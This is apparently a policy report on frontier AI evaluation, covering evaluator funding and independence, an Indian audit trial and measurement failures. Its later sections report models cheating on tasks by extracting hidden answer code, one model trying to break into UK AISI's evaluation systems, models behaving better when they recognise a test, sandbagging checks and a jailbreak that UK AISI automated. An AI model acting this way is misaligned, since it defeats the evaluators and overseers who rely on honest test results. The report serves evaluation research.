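UK AISI is the strongest of the public bodies. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that UK AISI's funding is almost six times CAISI's, which would be a little under $90 million a year. Developers' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but credited CAISI with none.

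The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, about enough for what IFP calls a "limited" version. CAISI also has problems that more money wouldn't fix. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader. Even federal agencies can struggle to get access to models. IFP says the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

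The EU has nearly the opposite problem, with the power to demand access to models but few staff to use it. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before it gained this power. By late September the safety unit had about 40, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports. Until then the AI Office will have to rely on outside experts, and it already pays METR for technical help.

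METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times CAISI's annual funding, although donors may pay it over several years. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to compete directly with frontier developers to hire the people it needs.

Governments find it harder to compete for staff. The AI Security Institute's August job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of the range, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest, nearly half the total. IFP's budget for CAISI assumes a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff, or about $350,000 each including other employment costs, and IFP expects senior researchers to need more.

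Computing power is another large cost. The institute promises "ample compute" in its advertisement, and METR gets much of its supply free from the companies it evaluates. The March theft gives an idea of what that supply is worth. At the thief's rate of $600,000 in three weeks, a year's use would cost more than $10 million, about two-thirds of CAISI's budget. An evaluator that lost its free supply might have to cut testing sharply, even with generous donors.

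### How long testers get

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers had much less time for the 2025 releases. They had a little over two weeks at most for o3 and, according to Charnock and colleagues, one week for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that went wrong. During longer access, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators spent a month testing may differ from the one it releases.

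Public documents from 2026 cover what testers could see in more detail than how long they had. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR had in detail but not the number of days. The White House framework allows the government up to 30 days, but only for models the framework covers. Testers have most clearly gained time outside the rush before a launch, in three-week attacks on companies' monitoring systems and in embedded assessments that last for months.

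### A rough estimate of the staff needed

A simple calculation gives a figure of the same order as the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues expected a public body to need. It rests on these assumptions:

- Six developers each make five major releases a year, or 30 in total.
- Twelve specialists test each release for the EU Code's 20 business days, with three each on weapons, hacking, loss of control and safeguards.
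- Building new tests and writing up the results takes as much time again.
- Each specialist works 220 days a year.

One release then takes 12 × 20 × 2 = 480 working days, and 30 releases take 14,400, a year's work for about 65 specialists. Launches tend to bunch together, so an evaluator would need spare capacity. Adding half as many specialists again brings the total to about 98. Adding one support worker for every six specialists, the low end of IFP's range, brings the staff to about 115. At IFP's rates, including its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing, they would cost roughly $52 million a year.

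The number of staff needed depends heavily on how much testing each release gets. If the same teams had only five days and reused old tests, the work would need about eight full-time specialists, which helps explain how organisations as small as METR have taken part in so many launches. If important updates doubled the number of releases to 60, the total would be about 230 people. Putting six evaluators inside each developer all year would add 36, not counting support staff. Better automated tests would reduce all these figures by an unknown amount.

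UK AISI is the only body in the table with about as many technical staff as the main estimate requires, but many of them do research instead of testing releases. METR would have to almost quadruple its technical staff. It could raise the money, since a year of this work would cost less than its donors promised in six months. Finding a hundred specialists will be harder, because evaluators and the companies they would test are all recruiting from the same small group of people.

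## Independence: who pays, chooses and dismisses the evaluator

Even an evaluator with a hundred specialists would depend on others to pay it, choose it for the job and let it back in to test the next model. Its staff may also have worked for the company they are testing, or hope to work there soon. Each of these ties gives the evaluator a reason to soften its report, and removing one leaves the others in place. METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although the company supplied free tokens. METR still needed Anthropic's invitation to do the assessment.

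### How the ties bind each kind of evaluator

| | State institutes | Research nonprofits | Commercial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | Mostly donors; developers often supply free computing | Clients, including developers |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The government, usually with the developer's agreement | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Who controls access to the next model | The developer, unless the law gives access, as in the EU | The developer | The developer before release; afterwards, any customer can buy access |
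| Where staff may have worked, or may go next | Developers and nonprofits | Developers and other evaluators | Developers and other clients |

Payment can compromise the independence of research organisations as well as commercial firms. OpenAI commissioned the research organisation Epoch AI to write 300 questions for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the questions and can see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI holds back. A rival could reasonably object to being ranked by a test that OpenAI owns. Epoch AI's published client list also includes Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and several investors. Having many clients makes Epoch AI less dependent on any one of them, but it also means that Epoch AI advises a regulator while working for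 companies that the regulator supervises.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick one whose methods seldom find much, so it has less need to pressure anyone. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that outside evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Developers also have some control over which results the public hears about. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can promote a finding by featuring it in a system card, and that even an alarming result can be good publicity for a model's abilities. Meta went further by privately testing 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. Simulations cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggest that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

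An evaluator that takes no money can still be influenced by the hope of future access. METR softened its Frontier Risk Report partly to protect working relationships, and state institutes that test models by agreement with developers have a similar incentive.

Existing rules are weak on staff who move between evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist includes a question on whether any of the staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He reports that one evaluator on METR's November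 assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A contributor to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also found a gap in the rules on ownership. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work. Meta's stake in Scale AI raises the same concern.

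Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the attack, said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right about the skills, and a ban on hiring from developers would leave few evaluators. Having evaluators declare their recent employers and current job talks would be far less restrictive.

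State institutes depend instead on politicians, who can redirect or silence them, as the American administration did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Political pressure could also distort their findings. A government in a dispute with a developer, as the American one was with Anthropic, might welcome a harsh report on that developer's models, and one that wants its AI industry to succeed might prefer mild reports on all domestic companies.

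### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outsiders. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

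The evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. If several evaluators share a donor, a change in that donor's priorities could weaken all of them at once. A second opinion from one of them is also less independent than it appears.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss a private contract. It also counts a short set of questions the same as a month of expert work. The 68% therefore measures how often developers cite their own tests, which may differ from those tests' share of influence on release decisions. Concentrated funding also does not prove that any funder changed a result.

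There is little direct evidence on that point in AI, and the best evidence comes from other kinds of audit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a simulation of evaluator capture, but the direction of its main result depended on the method. The market became slightly more concentrated when simple rules controlled the simulated actors, and slightly less concentrated in two runs where language models controlled them.

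### Why an auditor might keep quiet

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards, and the developer will soon decide whether to keep the auditor for four more years. Each year would bring the auditor $1 million in profit, so it may fear that reporting the fault would lose it the client and $4 million.

- After a favourable report, the chance of renewal is 90%. After a critical one, it is 50%.
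- Reporting the fault therefore costs the auditor an expected 0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million.
- If the auditor hides the fault and someone later discovers this, the auditor loses $10 million through lost clients and perhaps a lost licence.

Let *d* be the drop in the chance of renewal, *V* the value of the future work, *q* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss if the fault is discovered. An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault only when *q* × *L* is greater than *d* × *V*, which in this example means when the chance of discovery is above 16%.

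If someone else assigns the auditor, the developer can't punish a critical report, so *d* falls to zero. The auditor then does better to report a fault if there is any chance that hiding it would be discovered. Another remedy is to re-check one audit in five. If re-checks always find hidden faults, hiding one costs the auditor an expected $2 million, which is more than reporting it costs. But if re-checks catch only half of hidden faults, the expected cost of hiding one falls to $1 million, which is less than the cost of reporting it.

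The same reasoning applies to a nonprofit that charges nothing, with *V* as the value of continued access. Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. It is much easier to give a good client the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result, which is also much harder to prove afterwards.

### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. In the terms of the example, the consulting work had raised *V*.

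Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. These changes lowered *V* and raised *q* and *L*. But companies still hired and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues noted in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported compulsory rotation of auditors, which Congress didn't adopt. They knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally altered auditors' incentives, so they tested a reform intended to do this.

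### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant, and some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

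Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
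- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched those re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, a major air pollutant, they reported only 7% of readings as above the limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

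The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that couldn't hire or dismiss them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than the old system simply attracting dishonest firms.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was usually lenient about small violations, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

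The trial can't show which part of the system mattered most, because every treated plant got all the parts. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

### How far the result transfers to AI

Gujarat's old rules, which let plants choose their auditors, are a warning for the FRONTIER Act, under which companies would also choose their own licensed auditors. Recertification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports. The Act would let officials order a second assessment to check an auditor's findings and, judging by Gujarat's experience, they should do this often and at random.

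Re-checks would be harder in AI than for chimney emissions, where two engineers using the same equipment on the same chimney should get similar readings and a large gap is suspicious. Honest evaluators can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. Until the field agrees on measurements, a bonus for matching a re-check might mainly reward evaluators for using the same methods as the checker. Re-checks could still work for simpler facts, such as whether the reported scores match the test logs or whether the tested model was the one on sale.

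Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. If only two organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, choosing between them at random achieves little. Frontier AI audits also take longer to learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first get to know a client's books, and a developer's training systems are probably harder to understand.

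Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat audit scheme to copy, because it requires neither a large pool of auditors nor agreed measurements. But it wouldn't give an evaluator access, because most AI developers can still turn evaluators away. In Gujarat, a plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit.

### Four ways to move the money

Evaluators have asked for better protection. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. It would also bar frontier developers from owning embedded evaluators or doing other significant business with them. But the letter doesn't ask developers to give up choosing their evaluators, as three of these arrangements would:

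| Arrangement | Path of the money | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donor → evaluator | Usually the developer |
| Pooled fund | Developers → independent nonprofit → evaluator | The nonprofit |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in → clearinghouse → accredited auditor | The clearinghouse |
| Assignment by a public body | Taxes or a compulsory levy → public body → evaluator | The public body |

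Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, pay the assessors, and rotate those working with any one company. Six contributions of $10 million would total $60 million a year, enough for roughly 130 staff and their computing at IFP's rates.

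A developer that disliked a report could still stop contributing to the fund, but this would take money away from every assessor. That would be more conspicuous, and a weaker threat, than dropping the assessor that wrote the report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to launch the fund, which is practical but would give the developers' own industry body influence over the fund's design.

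The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse act as the intermediary by accrediting auditing firms, collecting fees from developers and assigning a firm to each audit. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it wants the government to oversee private auditors instead of judging models itself. Partisan officials could still favour certain firms when accrediting or assigning them. Choosing at random from the accredited firms, as in Gujarat, would give officials less opportunity to do so. A bigger weakness is that developers could choose whether to join and pay the fee, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to join.

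A public body with legal powers could solve that problem. Experts appointed by the EU's AI Office, for example, have no reason to fear displeasing the developer. The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring the evaluators that developers choose under the Code of Practice. The European Commission reported in October that the system would include criteria for financial and management independence. Scores could expose evaluators' obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still look for the most lenient evaluator with a good score.

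Philanthropy already pays for much of research evaluators' work, so they don't have to charge the companies they test. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this funding still ties them to the industry, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators. He asks how people would feel about "Cleaner Futures", an imaginary evaluator of oil companies funded by a charity with links to BP and Shell. His argument concerns the funding structure and whether the public can trust it, not any particular finding. Other critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi reported complaints about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI's existential risks and might welcome alarming results. Evaluators could answer both suspicions more easily if they published their donors' names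 and AI investments.

Donors have also started paying for tests that regulators need. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave the research group Apart Research $200,000 towards tests for the EU AI Office that measure manipulation by AI models. The grant means that developers don't pay for the regulator's evidence, but it leaves the AI Office relying on donations for work that its own budget should cover.

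## How an evaluation can fail to measure what it claims

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion, because several steps separate a test score from the claim people base on it. Every kind of evaluator, including the developer, has to take those steps.

Take the claim that a model can't give serious help with a biological attack. Suppose an evaluator asks the model 300 hard questions about virology and it does badly. The score supports the claim only if all of these are true:

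1. The questions are sound, the marking is correct, and the model didn't cheat or remember the answers.
2. The model couldn't have scored much higher with more time, better tools or different prompts.
3. The questions cover what an attacker would need to know.
4. The score is a good guide to what a person could do with the model's help.
5. The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
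6. Anything that never happened in the test will be very rare in use, even when people try to make it happen.

Leading models no longer do badly on such questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for human experts (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Anyone making the claim about a model like this has to argue that amateurs couldn't use its knowledge, or that its safeguards would stop them.

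### From test questions to a laboratory

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to). They split each benchmark into what it was supposed to measure, the task used to measure it, and the scoring. In one well-known benchmark, for example, the task is to solve school arithmetic problems, which stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning", and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

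Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Borrowed questions can also mislead in easily overlooked ways. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a model that passes may still fail with larger ones.

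The percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it. The benchmarks also come from academic papers published by 2024, and the private tests that evaluators run before a release could be better or worse.

Two studies from February 2026 show how much the choice of task matters in biology. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on computer-based problems with or without language models. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on the Virology Capabilities Test from 5.1% to 27.7%.

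Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models with their safety filters off. Nobody taught them the procedures. The core tasks together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

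So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. The group using models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models in the trial are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one step, choosing pieces of DNA and a method of joining them. Of the 60 people with models who got far enough to request materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The participants' inexperience at lab work therefore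 explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio published both articles, and neither shows a novice succeeding with a current model. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether a novice could.

A trial like this comes closest to testing the real danger, but evaluators can't run one before a release, when the results would matter most. The trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, so it relied on question sets, computer-based tasks and its own experts' judgement.

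Other differences between tests and real use are easier to fix. Earlier studies of whether chatbots admit to being AI mostly used questions written by researchers or machines, such as "Are you a robot?" UK AISI instead asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would try to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

### Scores that are too low

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to get a high one. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much one part of that effort, the computing budget, can affect the score. The institute estimated models' "time horizon", the length of hacking task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes 80% of the time. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimate for the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

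No model completed the institute's simulated 20-hour network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that models couldn't do it. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, found no point at which the gains from larger budgets levelled off.

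More computing doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model can't check a laboratory procedure that way, so tight budgets probably distort hacking tests more than biology tests.

The result can also depend on what OpenAI calls the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of what it has already done. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important details stayed available.

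Sometimes a test is too easy to find a model's limit. UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest ones nearly every time, even with a small budget.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, so the 61% describes GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the questions it answered, which may differ greatly from the help a customer could get. Refusal rates depend on which version the evaluator receives. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, the first version SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests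 from the start, so testing only those versions would have missed the weakness.

### Leaked questions and wrong marks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and for more than a year developers used it to show how well their models could code. Engineers had already checked every problem by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned.

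OpenAI picked the problems that were hardest for models, so the flaw rate for the whole set may be much lower. But about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty even if every other problem were sound.

Those flaws lowered scores, but leaked answers raised them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini could reproduce parts of the task and the original programmer's fix.

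OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some of the checks accepted incomplete work.

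Biology evaluators can reduce both problems by writing new questions and keeping them private. They can also compare a model's scores on different versions of a test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original virology test and a version designed to be harder to pass using shortcuts, which is some evidence that shortcuts don't explain its score.

### Cheating on the task

Models that work on long tasks can also find ways to score well without doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

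METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

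METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, basing that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers, even though it was an outside evaluator with unusually good access.

The problem has appeared in several models and at more than one evaluator. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked had tried to cheat on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that models had used the internet to look up answers.

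In one UK AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. UK AISI also found that asking a model about its conduct isn't a reliable check. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. The institute reviews transcripts by hand and with a second model, but says more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to catch.

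When an evaluation is used to show that a model lacks an ability, undetected cheating errs on the side of caution because it makes the model look more capable. Marking every cheat as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring system hasn't done the task, but it has shown some skill at hacking.

### Models that recognise a test or a tester

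Measuring what a model tends to do is harder, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of such awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Removing the awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. Tests that models can recognise therefore tend to make them look safer than they are.

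Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge, then checked whether it would deliberately do badly. GPT-5.5 answered correctly. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of those from the comparison condition. The model may have had no inclination to underperform, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised what Apollo was looking for.

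A model can also react to who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study published by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues in August 2026, examined this effect using 280 real and invented user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, made-up people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Most of the tests ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which already shows the model the user's email address. The researchers usually added a note with the person's name and occupation.

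Each identity then gave Claude the same four kinds of task, about 100 items of each, in which the user's identity should have made no difference. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline request. Compared with its treatment of ordinary Americans, Claude's average response to the well-known AI people changed in these ways:

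- It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said.
- It was 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem.
- It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.
- It wrote out its reasoning more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests.

Claude refused the AI group's requests about as often as other people's. Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Nothing indicates that she or anyone else sought this treatment. In tests of her identity on 24 models from six families, reported confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

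Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was the exception among recent models. The effect persisted in the newer models, but an evaluator who looked for it in their written reasoning would usually find nothing. Turning the reasoning off barely reduced the shift in Claude's confidence about the dilemmas, which suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

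The study has limits. The researchers mostly measured what models said about themselves or other answers. They scaled up the tasks that had shown an effect in a small pilot, where several tasks with more objective answers had shown none. For the main Claude models, they could read only summaries of the reasoning. An average shift of 1.5 points wouldn't change many safety conclusions. The finding matters more as a sign that a hidden cue can alter a model's behaviour without its influence appearing in the model's reasoning.

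Evaluators can vary the identities they use, but they can't be sure they have removed every cue. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and a cautious evaluator would both sample real use and test for new problems before they happen. Steinhardt says the field doesn't yet know how to solve the problem.

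### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose the questions are good, the marking is right, and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If it refuses all 300 dangerous requests an evaluator sends, it could still comply with a surprising number of others.

If the model fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

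(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 clean trials support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. To support "under one in 10,000", the evaluator would need 30,000 clean trials. A 300-trial test would miss a fault that appears once in every 1,000 requests about 74% of the time.

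The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model almost always answers a given question the same way, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound is closer to 10%.

A failure rate of 1% per attempt offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. A person who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

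Real attackers learn from each refusal, change the next prompt and reuse whatever works, so their attempts aren't independent. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the evaluator's requests are a random sample of those the model will receive, but an attacker looks for requests that the evaluator missed. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, it may work nearly every time, and others can copy it.

After UK AISI's specialists found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build software that carried the jailbreak through a whole conversation and applied it to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Testing thousands of additional ordinary requests might never have exposed that weakness. Reporting how much skilled effort it took to break the safeguards, or how much effort failed to break them, is more informative than reporting the percentage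 of prompts blocked.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside tests

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI addresses several of these failures. It asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing, because each needs a different set-up.

| Claim | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Use the best tools, prompts and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The set-up, effort and cost, and why they are realistic |
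| One model does better than another | Keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The shared conditions and their known limits |
| The safeguards hold | Use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount | The exact safeguards, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

Evaluators should review samples from every assessment for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken questions and deliberate underperformance, and explain how any confirmed cases changed the score. When METR did this for GPT-5.4, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6.

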